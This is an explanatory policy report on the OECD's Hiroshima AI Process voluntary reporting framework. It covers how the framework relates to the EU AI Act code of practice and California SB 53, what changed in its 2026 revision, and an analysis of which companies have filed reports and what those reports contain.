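# How voluntary AI company reporting connects with laws, standards and other commitments

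## What voluntary reporting is and how it can connect with other rules

Voluntary AI reporting means publishing an account of how an organisation manages the risks of its AI when no law requires one. Companies that train AI models do this, and so do some that only use them. The main international scheme is part of the Hiroshima AI Process, which the G7 group of large advanced economies began in May 2023. The G7 governments wrote a voluntary code of conduct with 11 actions for organisations that develop advanced AI. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body, runs the Hiroshima reporting framework, a questionnaire through which organisations report publicly on how they apply that code.

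Voluntary reports cover much of the same information as companies' other obligations and commitments. The European Union and several US states impose binding duties on developers of the most capable models, auditors certify companies against technical standards, and governments have collected public promises from company leaders. *The HAIP Reporting Framework* (Bogen, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) reviewed the first round of reports under the Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) and called for "deeper analysis of how the framework fits into existing governance mechanisms". Without that analysis, it is hard to tell whether a voluntary report saves work or adds anything to what a company must already disclose.

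### One set of tests, five readers

Suppose OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, is about to release a model, and its staff test whether the model can find and exploit software flaws without human help. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026, sorts such abilities into three tiers. A model in the top tier could break into many well-defended critical systems on its own, using previously unknown flaws. Five audiences have an interest in the test results.

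Reporting to the OECD is optional. In the current questionnaire, *Hiroshima AI Process Voluntary Reporting Framework V2.0*, organisations tick the testing methods they use, such as red teaming, in which testers attack a system as an adversary would. They also describe who decides on a release and what evidence that person needs. Neither answer has to include a score for any particular model. The OECD published reports from OpenAI in April 2025 and October 2026.

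The EU's AI Act sets legal duties for providers of "general-purpose AI models", which can do many different tasks, and extra duties for those whose models pose "systemic risk", meaning large-scale risk from the most capable models. Providers can show that they meet these duties by following the EU code of practice, though artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) notes that they may use other methods. Signatories give the AI Office, the European Commission's supervisor for these models, a Safety and Security Model Report before they put a model on the market. According to *The EU's General Purpose AI Code of Practice*, a summary by the law firm BCLP, the report details how they identified, analysed and reduced systemic risk.

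Under *California SB 53* (2025), a large developer must publish a transparency report by the time it releases a new frontier model. The report summarises the developer's assessments of catastrophic risk, their results and how far outside evaluators took part. OpenAI treats this report as its EU model report under a Californian name.

A security auditor has a narrower view, and cares more about who could access the unreleased model than about how well it can hack. OpenAI is certified to ISO 27001, an information security standard, and undergoes SOC 2 Type II audits, which test whether security controls worked over a period of time. Anthropic (2025) has a certificate for ISO/IEC 42001, a standard for managing AI, and lists it among its risk assessments. An audit against that standard is closer to model testing, but the certificate covers a management process rather than the safety of a particular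 model.

Everyone else gets the system card, which OpenAI publishes when it launches a model and which describes the model's testing, capabilities and limits. California accepts a system card as the transparency report if it contains the required information, so two of the five audiences may read the same document.

### Internal, public and confidential reporting

The full record of the hacking tests stays inside the company, including the logs, the test code and the disputes over borderline results. OpenAI also keeps a written justification of why it considers a model's remaining risk acceptable. Staff need all this to make decisions, but outsiders see much less of it, so Bogen and colleagues treat internal documentation and public disclosure as separate activities. Internal records help a company find its own problems. Public reports usually have less detail and are unlikely on their own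 to assure anyone that a company manages risk well, but customers and researchers can use them to compare companies.

*Pre-Deployment Information Sharing* (Pistillo and Stix, 2024) describes how Anthropic's 2024 safety policy provided different levels of detail to different audiences. A small group of staff would see an almost complete report on a model's dangerous capabilities, and other staff would see a redacted summary. Anthropic would notify the US government if the model needed stronger protections than the standard ones, and would publish the key findings when it released the model.

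Confidential reporting is for information that is useful to a government but would cause harm or weaken a company's competitive position if made public. *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) proposes that developers share details of training runs and planned applications only with governments. They would share test results, incidents and safeguards with governments, independent experts and other developers that contribute their own reports. The paper acknowledges that the two categories overlap, since a technique for making a model behave well is both a commercial asset and a safety measure.

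California has a confidential channel of this sort. Large developers send its Office of Emergency Services summaries of the catastrophic risks from internal use of their models every three months, or on another reasonable schedule they set. The state exempts these summaries from its public records law. Developers may also redact trade secrets or details that endanger security from documents they must publish, but they have to explain each redaction and keep the original text for five years. Under the EU's *General Purpose AI Code of Practice, Transparency Chapter*, signatories privately give relevant information about a model to the companies that build on it, and to the AI Office on request.

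The OECD publishes every Hiroshima report in full, does not review or redact it, and tells organisations to leave out confidential information. Under the rules in its *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0*, the OECD may request non-public supporting material, but its staff do not assess the substance of what companies submit. A company can tick a box to show that it shares test results with regulators, but it has to send them the results separately.

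### The level at which a document works

Documents also differ in what they describe. Researchers have developed separate formats for datasets, models and systems. Bogen and colleagues place the Hiroshima reports above these, at the level of the whole institution. Incident reports belong in a separate category.

| Level | What the document describes | Typical document |
|---|---|---|
| Dataset | The contents of the data, with possible biases | Datasheet, data card |
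| Model | How the developer built the model, how it performs, what risks it carries | Model card, EU model report |
| System | The product around the model: purpose, inputs, outputs, interacting parts | System card |
| Organisation | Policies, responsibilities and decisions across the company | Hiroshima report, safety framework |
| Incident | One harmful or dangerous event | Notice to California's Office of Emergency Services |

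A model is the trained network alone, while a system also includes the filters, tools and interface that turn it into a product. The difference matters legally because the EU code's safety chapter, the *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), applies to providers of models with systemic risk and not to AI systems. Yet some risks are hard to see in the model alone. OpenAI, for example, thinks it can handle large-scale manipulation of the public better by monitoring the product after release than by testing the model beforehand. A document's name doesn't reliably show whether it covers a model or a system, because developers often write a "system card" about a single model.

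An organisational report can connect these pieces and show who has the authority to stop a release, which no datasheet or model card would reveal. But a company can truthfully report that it red-teams its models before release without saying how the latest one did. Some organisations also write about particular models. Of the first 24 that reported under the Hiroshima framework, Bogen and colleagues count 13 that wrote about the whole company, ten that mixed company policies with particular models, and one that wrote mainly about a model.

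Incident notices differ most from this kind of report. The four items on California's form are the date, why the event qualifies, a short plain description, and whether it involved the developer's internal use of a model. The developer normally has 15 days to file it. An annual account of how a company handles incidents cannot replace this notice.

### Five ways two mechanisms can be related

The connection between two reporting mechanisms can be loose or legally binding. The five-part ordering below is this report's own, not an established classification.

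The loosest way to connect voluntary reporting with other rules is to cite them in a report. For example, the OECD's questionnaire lists the EU code of practice among the standards and practices that an organisation may say it uses. Selecting the code informs readers but does not change anyone's obligations. The OECD (2026) presents its alignment with other risk management systems as a way to promote interoperability, the degree to which information produced for one mechanism can be used under another.

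A company can sometimes use the same evidence for a voluntary report and for other commitments. Anthropic's web page on its voluntary commitments describes its risk assessments once and tags them as relevant to the Hiroshima code and to two sets of commitments made in Seoul. Anthropic's *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025) mostly refers readers to that page.

Equivalence goes further, because an authority formally decides that meeting one set of requirements counts as meeting another. California's Office of Emergency Services may designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document whose incident-reporting standards are substantially equivalent to the state's or stricter. A developer that declares it will follow the designated document complies with the state's incident-reporting section to the extent that it meets the federal standards, and violates state law if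 it falls short of them. The office can designate only federal documents, so a Hiroshima report could not qualify. The OECD also states that participation in Hiroshima reporting "does not constitute compliance with, or equivalence to, other frameworks".

Lawmakers can also turn a voluntary practice into a duty. California's legislators noted in SB 53 that the major developers already published safety frameworks by choice, but that not all of them reported consistently or in enough detail. The legislators therefore made publication mandatory. Anthropic wrote a new compliance document for California and kept its older, voluntary Responsible Scaling Policy to describe what it believes best practice should be. OpenAI (2026) likewise kept its Preparedness Framework for practices that go beyond the law.

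Finally, two mechanisms may cover the same topics without being linked. California and the OECD both seek information on outside testing, incident response and internal governance, but SB 53's reporting sections do not mention the Hiroshima scheme. The closest provision requires developers to describe how they incorporate international standards and industry best practices, which leaves a company free to include the Hiroshima code or omit it.

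The relationship between two mechanisms can fall under several of these headings. For example, the OECD cites the EU code, and a company can use the same test results for its Hiroshima report and for the code, but the report does not count as compliance with the code.

### What overlap costs and what it is good for

The most obvious drawback is duplicate work. A company the size of OpenAI can maintain two frameworks and a system card for each model. But people consulted by Bogen and colleagues said that small and medium-sized companies may lack the staff and policy knowledge to complete even one questionnaire. Reusing text reduces the work. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), a sample document from a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, draws on the EU code, SB 53 and the common elements of company policies. When companies link to existing text instead of repeating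 it, however, readers have to do some of the work. A third of the first 24 Hiroshima reports relied heavily on links, and a company can change a linked page at any time, which makes it hard to establish later what it had reported.

Definitions also conflict. California counts a risk as catastrophic if a single incident of certain kinds could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. OpenAI uses "systemic risk" for both California's concept and the EU's. Its combined definition mentions more than 50 deaths but not serious injuries, and it adds harmful manipulation, which is not one of California's kinds of incident. OpenAI also warns that its Preparedness Framework may define catastrophic risk differently. Someone comparing its documents could easily mistake a difference in wording for a difference in safety, or miss a real difference.

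Companies can also engage in forum shopping, which means picking the least demanding mechanism and presenting their participation as proof of good conduct. Voluntary schemes leave room for this, while binding law limits it because a developer that SB 53 covers cannot opt out. The evidence of forum shopping is indirect. Bogen and colleagues found that some developers of the largest models relied on material they had already published and stayed vague about how their policies work in practice, even though they had the capacity to answer in detail. This is selective disclosure, which is related to forum shopping but distinct from it.

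Some of the repetition is useful because the audiences differ. A hospital choosing an AI supplier cannot see a confidential notice filed in California, and would learn little from its four items if it could. The hospital could learn more from an account of how the supplier tests its products and who is responsible when they fail.

Outsiders can also check one account of a company's tests against a second account of the same tests. Kolt and colleagues expect such scrutiny to push less cautious developers to invest more in safety. It matters particularly for Hiroshima reports, because the OECD does not verify them but can delist an organisation whose conduct does not match its submission. If a Hiroshima report contradicted a document that California law required the company to publish, on pain of civil penalties, that would be a reason to look more closely. Agreement between the two documents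 is weak evidence of accuracy when both copy from the same web page.

Voluntary schemes also make it easier to try out new questions. In version 2.0, the OECD added questions about AI agents, which are systems that plan and act with some autonomy. These include how an organisation assesses the risks when several agents interact. If a question works poorly, the OECD can drop it at the next revision, whereas a poor definition in a statute stays until legislators amend it. However, companies can stop participating in a voluntary scheme. Anthropic saw it as a merit of SB 53 that developers could no longer quietly abandon their transparency practices once models became more capable or competition intensified.

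## The Hiroshima reporting framework and its 2026 revision

The Hiroshima AI Process began as a discussion among governments about generative AI, and almost two years passed before companies had a reporting form to fill in. On 20 May 2023, at their summit in Hiroshima, the G7 leaders told their ministers to set up a working group with the OECD and the Global Partnership on AI, another intergovernmental body. The leaders suggested topics such as copyright, transparency and disinformation. By September the ministers considered a code of conduct for AI developers urgent and had prepared a basic outline, according to *Results of the G7 Digital and Tech Ministers’ Meeting* (2023), a notice from Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications. On 30 October the G7 leaders welcomed the finished code and a set of guiding principles, and called on developers to commit to the code (G7, 2023).

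The G7 wrote the *Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct for Organizations Developing Advanced AI Systems* as a stopgap, asking organisations to follow the code's actions "while governments develop more enduring and/or detailed governance and regulatory approaches". It therefore expected voluntary practice and binding rules to coexist, and allowed each jurisdiction to apply the code in its own way. It also promised to propose ways of monitoring what organisations did.

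The G7's digital ministers took up that promise in March 2024 in Verona and Trento. In their *Ministerial Declaration* (2024), usually called the Trento Declaration, they planned to monitor organisations that commit to the code voluntarily, with OECD support. They wanted to make developers more accountable and to learn whether the code has any effect. The second aim is hard to meet with a questionnaire, because a company can describe its practices without showing that the code changed them. The ministers also encouraged work to make AI governance frameworks interoperable, while accepting that G7 members would choose different policies.

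The OECD drafted a questionnaire with outside experts and tested it between 9 July and 6 September 2024. Twenty organisations from ten countries took part, including large technology companies, start-ups, research institutions and firms that audit AI. The *Overview of the OECD pilot of the Hiroshima artificial intelligence process* (2024), a summary by Italy's G7 presidency, lists the planned next steps, starting with mapping existing AI reporting frameworks to prevent duplication and then using that map to shorten the questionnaire.

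The G7 agreed on the questions and the basic operating rules at the end of 2024, and the OECD opened the framework on 7 February 2025. Thirteen companies had already pledged to report, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI.

### From 11 actions to 39 questions

In brief, the code's 11 actions for organisations are:

1. Identify, evaluate and reduce risks throughout an AI system's life, including before release.
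2. Find and deal with vulnerabilities, incidents and misuse after release.
3. Publish what systems can and cannot do, and which uses are appropriate.
4. Share safety information and report incidents to other developers, governments, researchers and civil society.
5. Adopt and disclose policies on governance and risk management.
6. Invest in physical security, cybersecurity and protection against insiders.
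7. Use watermarks or similar techniques so that people can recognise AI-generated content.
8. Give priority to research that reduces risks.
9. Give priority to AI that helps with problems such as climate change, health and education.
10. Help to develop international technical standards, and adopt them where appropriate.
11. Manage the quality of data, and protect personal data and intellectual property.

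*Reporting framework for the Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct*, the first version of the OECD's questionnaire, groups 39 questions under seven themes and marks which of the code's actions each theme covers. Version 2.0 keeps the themes and their links to the code but has fewer main questions.

| Theme | Code actions | Questions in version 1 | Main questions in version 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
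| Identifying and evaluating risks | 1, 4, 6, 10 | 8 | 6 |
| Managing risks and information security | 1, 2, 4, 6, 10, 11 | 8 | 8 |
| Transparency about advanced AI systems | 3, 4, 5, 10, 11 | 5 | 6 |
| Governance and incident management | 2, 4, 5, 10, 11 | 8 | 5 |
| Recognising AI-generated content | 7, 10 | 2 | 2 |
| Research and investment in safety | 1, 7, 8 | 4 | 2 |
| Human and global interests | 9 | 4 | 2 |
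| Total | | 39 | 31 |

Because the actions and themes overlap, a reader can't easily mark each action in a report as done or not done. Technical standards, the subject of action 10, are relevant to five of the seven themes. Several of the 39 questions also combined separate topics. One covered the metrics used to evaluate risk, who can report vulnerabilities, and rewards for people who disclose them, with a single box for the answer. A company could write at length about the metrics and skip the other two topics.

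Some questions follow the code closely. Under action 6, for example, developers should have a robust programme for detecting insider threats, meaning staff or contractors who might steal or sabotage a model. In version 1, the OECD asked only whether the organisation had such a programme. In version 2.0, it offers a list of measures to tick: vetting staff, monitoring for unauthorised access, training, and procedures for escalating suspicions.

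Other parts of the code had no counterpart in version 1. Action 1 lists seven kinds of risk that organisations commit to consider in their testing, "as appropriate", including help with making chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, offensive hacking, and models that copy themselves. Version 1 had questions on bias and privacy but none on weapons, offensive hacking or self-copying models, so a developer could answer all 39 questions without mentioning them. Version 2.0 partly closes this gap with a tick box for organisations that require extra safeguards once a model reaches a dangerous level of ability. The examples given are weapons, cyberattacks and advanced autonomy.

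### How an organisation files a report

Under the OECD's rules, an organisation can take part in the reporting framework only if it is based in a country that belongs to the OECD or the Global Partnership on AI, or that adheres to the OECD's Recommendation on AI, an international set of principles.

Staff can pass around a Word copy of the questionnaire to collect answers, but they have to submit the report through the OECD's website. The OECD estimated that completing the report would take three to four hours for version 1, depending on how easily staff could find the information and coordinate. This seems optimistic for a large company, whose security, legal, research and policy teams would all have to contribute and approve the text.

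The organisation then attests that its answers are accurate and true to the best of its knowledge at the time of submission. This protects a company that makes an honest mistake. An accurate report can still become out of date, for instance if the company dissolves its safety team a month later, so the OECD requires a new report at least every 12 months and may ask for additional submissions in between.

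Before publication, OECD staff check only that the organisation is in an eligible country, has answered every question and has provided working links. An organisation that has committed to the code and completed the questionnaire appears on the "HAIP Brand" page of the OECD's website, which shows participants' names and logos.

The OECD can remove an organisation from that page on four grounds:

- It turns out not to be based in an eligible country.
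- It has not reported for more than a year.
- It does not respond in time to a request for an additional submission.
- It acted in a way that does not match its report, or gave information that was not true to the best of its knowledge.

The OECD can establish the first three grounds from its own records. Only the fourth concerns whether a report is true, and it depends on outside evidence, such as a journalist's investigation, a court case or a former employee's account. The rules don't name anyone to investigate a complaint, and removal is optional even when a ground applies.

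Removal from the brand page does not delete a company's report. In November 2026 the OECD's public list still included reports that SoftBank and the Israeli company AI21 had filed in spring 2025, with no later report from either. Readers need to check a report's date before treating it as a description of current practice.

### What changed in version 2.0

The OECD launched version 2.0 of the framework in Paris on 28 May 2026, after a pilot with organisations from seven countries. It wanted more small and medium-sized enterprises to take part, and more organisations that build on or use other companies' models. By the launch, 57 organisations had pledged to use the new version, according to *広島AIプロセス「報告枠組み」参加に向けた手引き* (2026), the Japanese communications ministry's guide for new participants. Only 25 had reported by the start of that month.

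Respondents now begin by selecting one or more roles. A model developer trains models, an application developer builds products around them, and a deployer uses those products. The OECD (2026) says that selecting roles lets each organisation concentrate on the questions most relevant to its work.

The OECD recommends 21 of the 31 main questions to all three roles. Only one question, on the sources of training data, is for model developers alone. Deployers can skip some questions, such as those on secure testing and rewards for people who report flaws. They can also answer the cybersecurity questions by stating that a contract makes their model or infrastructure provider responsible. This is sensible for a small firm that rents a model over the internet and has no access to its inner workings, but a reader would then have to look for the provider's own report, if there is one.

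The rules for small participants were not entirely consistent during the transition. On the website for the 2.0 pilot, the OECD still required organisations to answer every question, although the new questionnaire labels the roles that questions are intended for and has many "not applicable" boxes. An organisation can meet the requirement by ticking "not applicable" on questions meant for other roles, but it still has to read them.

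The larger change is in how companies answer. Version 1 consisted almost entirely of empty text boxes, while most questions in version 2.0 have a list of options to tick, often followed by a request for details. These follow-ups bring the total from 31 main questions to more than 70, so companies have less to write but still have many questions to read. Readers can also count the ticked answers and compare them across companies.

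Three pairs of questions show what the OECD gained and lost by rewriting them.

| Subject | Version 1 | Version 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Unacceptable risk | How the organisation classifies "different types of risks related to AI, such as unreasonable risks" | How it defines "thresholds at which severe risks, unless adequately mitigated, may be considered 'unreasonable'" |
| Secure testing | "When does testing take place in secure environments, if at all, and how?" | "What security measures are used in testing AI systems?" |
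| Widespread harm | How it works with others on risks, "in particular systemic risks" | How it works with others on risks with "broad and potentially cascading socio-economic impacts" |

The new question on unacceptable risk is more demanding than the version 1 question, which an organisation could answer by listing its categories of risk. The OECD now asks organisations at what point they consider a risk unacceptable, in a text box separate from the tick boxes on classification. A model developer might describe a capability threshold, such as a model's ability to help a novice make a biological weapon. A deployer might instead use the severity of the harm, including how many people it would affect and whether it is reversible. Organisations with no formal thresholds may describe how they make decisions about severe risks. This is a reasonable concession to small firms, but the largest developers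 can use it too.

The revised question on secure testing is somewhat weaker. The original asked when, "if at all", an organisation tested in a secure environment, so an organisation had to either say at what stage it did so or admit that it did not. The new version lists 15 measures, including isolated test environments, limits on internet access and audit logs. Respondents should tick those that apply to "any AI technologies" they develop or deploy. A company could therefore truthfully tick a measure that it uses for only one product, and readers would not know this unless the company chose to explain.

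Although version 2.0 replaced some fuller answers with tick boxes, it requires more detail about incident reports. Version 1 had a yes-or-no question on whether organisations use these reports to identify risks. Organisations now have to explain how they use them to find new problems, update their risk assessments and start corrective action.

The third pair concerns "systemic risks", a term with a legal meaning in the EU that neither the Hiroshima code nor the first questionnaire defined. The OECD replaced it with a description of the harm, which made the question easier for a bank or a transport company to answer without knowing EU law. The description is close to an item in the code's list of risks, an event that sets off a chain reaction across a city, a community or a whole field of activity. The older term still appears in a tick box about published documents, for organisations that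 disclose thresholds for systemic risks. Someone searching the reports for "systemic risks" could now miss relevant answers.

Version 1 did not mention AI agents. Organisations now state whether they develop or deploy them and which controls they apply, such as limits on the tools an agent can use, human oversight, monitoring and logs of its actions. Another question covers emergency controls, such as interrupting an agent partway through a task or withdrawing its authority. Organisations can also tick a box to report that they tell users when a system is acting on its own, such as when it makes a purchase or sends a message for them.

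These questions cover very different practices. A company can tick the same box for human oversight whether its agent needs a person's approval before sensitive actions or merely gives the user a way to interrupt it. An agent that must get approval before spending money is under much tighter control than one its user could have stopped. Elsewhere the OECD invites companies to explain how they assess and manage the risks of agents, so a careful company can specify there which kind of oversight it uses.

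Most questions also have a field for the tools or metrics that an organisation uses. The organisation can name entries from the OECD's online Catalogue of Tools and Metrics for Trustworthy AI or propose additions to it. If two companies name the same test, a researcher can look up how it works and has a better basis for comparing them. However, companies do not have to report the test's result in this field.

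Finally, the OECD changed some of the subject matter. It removed the UN's Sustainable Development Goals from the questions on public benefit, where organisations now report on "AI projects that aim to deliver societal or public benefits". In the question on data quality, it replaced "harmful bias" with "fairness". The Hiroshima code still refers to both the goals and "harmful bias". Because the framework is meant to monitor how organisations apply the code, these small edits make it a little harder to match answers to the code's text. They also complicate comparisons between a company's first and second reports.

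### Interoperability without equivalence

The OECD states that a Hiroshima report is not equivalent to compliance with other frameworks. In the same disclaimer, it says that listing an organisation neither endorses its practices or AI systems nor certifies that it complies with the Hiroshima code itself. A listed company can therefore say that it committed to the code and reported on how it applies it, but not that the OECD found it compliant.

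This is hard to reconcile with how the OECD has promoted the framework. At the launch in February 2025, the OECD (2025) said it aimed for "interoperability and consistency across international AI governance mechanisms". A post on its AI policy website, *How the G7's new AI reporting framework could shape the future*, went further and claimed that the framework "reduces redundancy in reporting requirements". By the launch of version 2.0, the OECD described the aim as interoperability "of AI systems around the world". This is probably just loose wording, since a questionnaire cannot make software work together, but it leaves the aim less clear than before.

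The first questionnaire offered little support for the claim about redundancy. It included general questions about international standards but named no AI law, standard or company commitment. The G7 had planned to map other reporting frameworks after the 2024 pilot, but a company filling in version 1 could not tell from the form which of its answers would be useful elsewhere.

Version 2.0 is better in this respect, though unevenly. Its closest links are to the New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments, which are voluntary pledges for AI companies. A question on publishing statistics about how people use AI comes from the first commitment, and a tick box on testing models in several languages comes from the second. Notes in the OECD's questionnaire point out both links, so a company that made the pledges can see which answers relate to them. Neither topic appears in that form in the 11 actions,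 so the questionnaire now also collects information on promises outside the Hiroshima code.

The links to other frameworks are looser. The OECD names the EU code of practice, the US government's AI Risk Management Framework and several international standards only as options to tick or as examples, and does not match its questions to particular measures in them. A company that ticks the EU code still has to work out which parts of its EU documents answer each OECD question.

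The disclaimer and the aim are compatible if interoperability means only reusing information, which version 2.0 makes easier than version 1 did. The claim about redundant requirements is much harder to defend, because the OECD cannot waive EU or California requirements.

The OECD may eventually have some figures on what compliance costs companies. In version 2.0, it asks organisations to estimate the staff time and annual expenses they devote to compliance. The question is optional and does not separate the cost of Hiroshima reporting from other compliance costs.

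## What companies have reported so far

By the end of November 2026, the OECD had published 60 Hiroshima reports from 44 organisations. The 25 reports from 2025 answer the first questionnaire, and the other 35 answer version 2.0. A company looking for ideas can learn from any clear description of how another organisation works, but the first reports seldom gave answers that readers could compare and verify. Customers need such answers to compare suppliers, and researchers need them to check whether developers keep their promises.

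### Who has filed, and who has only pledged

Organisations in Japan and the United States filed most of the reports in the first round. Bogen and colleagues studied 24 of the 25 reports, leaving out one that the Indian company Infosys filed at the end of December. Nine of the 24 came from Japan and seven from the United States. Eighteen of the 24 organisations had at least 250 employees, three had between 50 and 249, and three had fewer than ten. No organisation with 10 to 49 employees took part. The filers included OpenAI, Anthropic and a preparatory school in South Korea.

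No French organisation reported in 2025, but nine of the 31 reports that the OECD published on 2 October 2026 came from France, more than from any other country. France held the G7 presidency in 2026 and hosted the launch of version 2.0, so active recruitment probably explains much of the increase. No organisation from Italy or the United Kingdom, which are also G7 members, has reported in either round.

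So far, pledges have been a poor guide to which organisations report. The OECD's May 2026 list of pledges includes 56 organisations, but only 21 of them had a version 2.0 report on the OECD's website by 30 November. The other 35 include Amazon, Mistral AI, SoftBank, Capgemini and Zalando. They still have time to meet their pledges. The OECD first asked for reports by 1 September, but it now plans to use any that arrive by 15 January 2027 in its next analysis. Another 14 organisations filed reports without appearing on the list, including Anthropic and the Japanese companies NTT and Hitachi.

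Sixteen of the 25 organisations that reported in the first round reported again in the second. The OECD invites organisations to update their reports annually, but by the end of November the other nine had all gone more than a year without doing so. Bogen and colleagues found that fewer than half of the 17 organisations on the task force that advised on the framework had filed a report in the first round.

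Most of the best-known American model developers have reported at least once.

| Developer | Report in 2025 | On the pledge list, May 2026 | Version 2.0 report by 30 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | April | Yes | Yes |
| Anthropic | April | No | Yes |
| Google | April | Probably | Probably |
| Microsoft | April | Yes | Yes |
| Amazon | October | Yes | No |
| Cohere (Canada) | None | Yes | Yes |
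| Mistral AI (France) | None | Yes | No |
| Meta | None | No | No |
| xAI | None | No | No |

AI21 in Israel and Preferred Networks in Japan, which also develop models, filed only in 2025. No Chinese developer filed in either round. Someone using the reports to survey the most capable models would therefore miss several important companies and would have only an old report for Amazon.

A newly published report can describe practices from several months earlier. For example, the OECD published Anthropic's second report on 2 October but labels it a second-quarter 2026 report.

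### What the first reports contain

Bogen and colleagues, who work mainly at the Brookings Institution and the Center for Democracy and Technology, read the 24 reports and interviewed people who had designed the framework, worked for developers and deployers, or represented civil society. They also surveyed the AI community and received 110 responses. This was a convenience sample, made up of people the team could reach and who chose to answer. Among those who gave an affiliation, researchers were the largest group. The results are useful for finding problems with the framework, but they can't show how common an opinion is among AI companies.

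About half of the respondents knew of the framework but did not know it in detail. People who answer a survey about AI reporting probably know more about the subject than most people in the field, so awareness in the field may be lower.

The reports ranged from 9 to 60 pages, and half were no longer than 17. Microsoft's was the longest, and the shortest came from Data Privacy and AI, a tiny German consultancy. Anthropic's had ten pages. Length is a poor guide to content. The second-longest report, for example, at 43 pages, came from TELUS Digital, a Canadian IT services company that marked several sections "not applicable" because it does not deploy advanced AI systems.

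Companies had to decide for themselves what the questions covered. Besides the split between company-wide and model-specific reports, Bogen and colleagues found that eight organisations wrote mainly as developers, six wrote mainly as deployers, and ten mixed the two or took another approach. A customer may therefore be unable to compare two good answers to the same question, because one company may describe how it tests a model it trained while the other describes how it approaches software it bought.

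Some organisations used links to add detail to an answer, but others gave a link instead of an answer. About a third of the reports also referred readers back to their own earlier answers. Large companies with plenty of published documentation tended to link heavily, while smaller ones more often explained their practices in the report itself. A reader could therefore learn more from a little-known company's report than from a leading developer's, even though the leading developer's practices matter more to the public.

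In their reports, organisations described red-teaming programmes and safety evaluations but rarely gave numbers such as error rates or benchmark scores. Two companies could therefore give identical answers about testing whether users can trick a chatbot into giving dangerous instructions, even if the tricks worked in 1% of attempts at one company and 40% at the other.

Most organisations also did not separate practices already in place from those they were planning or trying out, which makes their reports harder to use as evidence. For example, "We assess third-party models for security risks" could describe a check on every purchase or a pilot in one department. Without knowing which, a reader cannot later test whether the claim was true.

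Some of the vagueness came from the questionnaire, because many of its questions asked whether an organisation did something but not how. On privacy, for instance, companies tended to confirm that they had policies but said little about how they remove personal details from training data or stop a model from revealing what users have typed. Companies could have volunteered these details, but they could complete the form without them.

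The gaps in the reports varied by type of organisation. Telecommunications and IT services firms described their ethics committees and legal reviews thoroughly but said little about risks specific to the most advanced models. Many smaller developers described their testing in detail but covered governance only briefly. Some small firms also used the report partly as advertising, listing the many standards they followed to look more mature than their size suggested. A blank or thin section may therefore reflect a company's place in the market as much as the quality of its risk management.

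The OECD read much the same material more favourably. In *How are AI developers managing risks?*, Perset and Fialho Esposito analysed the first 20 reports for the OECD, covering all seven themes of the questionnaire. The OECD's announcement of the analysis (2025) described organisations as developing increasingly sophisticated ways to evaluate and reduce risks, including adversarial testing and using AI tools to understand how models behave. According to MLex's trade press summary, *Larger AI developers have more advanced risk assessments, OECD says* (2025), larger developers tended to have more advanced systems for assessing risks to society as a whole, while smaller ones concentrated on specific risks and shared information with clients directly in their contracts.

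The point about contracts suggests that a short public report can coexist with fuller disclosure to paying customers. The finding about larger developers is harder to interpret, because the OECD did not verify what companies wrote, and a large company has more staff both to carry out its practices and to write about them. The reports can show which companies describe advanced risk assessments, but not how much better those assessments work.

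*A hint of an AI ‘Brussels effect’?* (Hersey, 2025) notes that the voluntary G7 reports varied widely, which it attributes partly to the unstructured form. It also notes that the reports emphasised EU legislation as an influence on how companies govern AI. This suggests that at least some organisations used the reports to describe practices they had shaped around binding EU rules.

### Why companies report, and to whom

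One reason for the unevenness is that companies wrote for different readers. Researchers at the University of Tokyo interviewed 11 of the first 19 participants, mostly Japanese but including four American companies, then met with a wider group in Tokyo in June 2025. *Feedback on a quiet revolution in AI transparency*, a summary on the OECD's website, describes five audiences that shaped how companies approached their reports. Companies writing for international bodies such as the OECD wanted to be visible in AI governance and to show that they were in line with international practice. Others wrote for policymakers.

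These motives affect what a company writes. An official who wants to know whether a company supports the Hiroshima code may be satisfied with a statement of principles, but an engineer at another company would want to know how often the first company repeats its security tests. A company that tries to satisfy both is likely to write a general report, which fits what Bogen and colleagues found.

The interviews only covered companies that had already reported, so they can't show why others didn't. Bogen and colleagues sought out people outside that group and heard that the open-ended format may discourage companies from reporting, because staff have to spend time deciding what to include and how to present it. Small firms that build on other companies' models often can't see how the supplier trained or tested the model, so they lack the information to answer several of the questions.

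Companies can have commercial reasons both to publish reports and to resist having them compared. In a post on the OECD's website, *HAIP is transforming transparency from a compliance burden to a competitive advantage*, Salesforce, an American business software company that filed in both rounds, argued that the framework can turn transparency into an advantage over competitors. For that to work, customers must be able to tell a strong report from a weak one. But the Tokyo researchers met objections when they proposed a system for ranking or scoring the reports. Bogen and colleagues suspect that companies may resist closer comparison if it would expose gaps in their own practices.

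### Checking one company's answers

Anthropic's April 2025 report illustrates what an outsider could verify. In the transparency section, the OECD asked whether organisations publish clear documentation of their systems' capabilities, limitations and appropriate uses. It then asked how often they update the documentation, how they reflect major new releases in it, and which items from a list of information it includes.

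Anthropic answered the first follow-up by pointing to its Transparency Hub, a set of web pages about its practices, and to the system card for its model Claude 3.7 Sonnet. It did not say how often it updates either. It answered the second follow-up by saying that it publishes model cards, system cards or addendums with every model release. It answered the third by saying that its public documents contain everything on the OECD's list, including red-teaming results and assessments of risks such as discrimination and loss of privacy.

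The claim about new releases is the easiest to check. A researcher can list every model Anthropic has released since the report, look for a card or addendum for each, and compare the dates. A single missing document would show that the company had not kept to its stated practice. Checking the claim about content takes longer, because the researcher has to compare a card with the OECD's list and decide whether a short passage on a topic such as human rights counts. Even if the card covered every item on the list, the researcher would not know whether Anthropic had run other tests and left out the results.

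Other answers in the same report are much harder to test.

| What Anthropic reported | What an outsider can check | What stays unknown |
|---|---|---|
| It publishes a card or addendum with each model release | Whether a document exists for each release, and its date | Whether the document includes every relevant test |
| Its public documents contain all the listed information | Whether each item appears | Whether the results are accurate |
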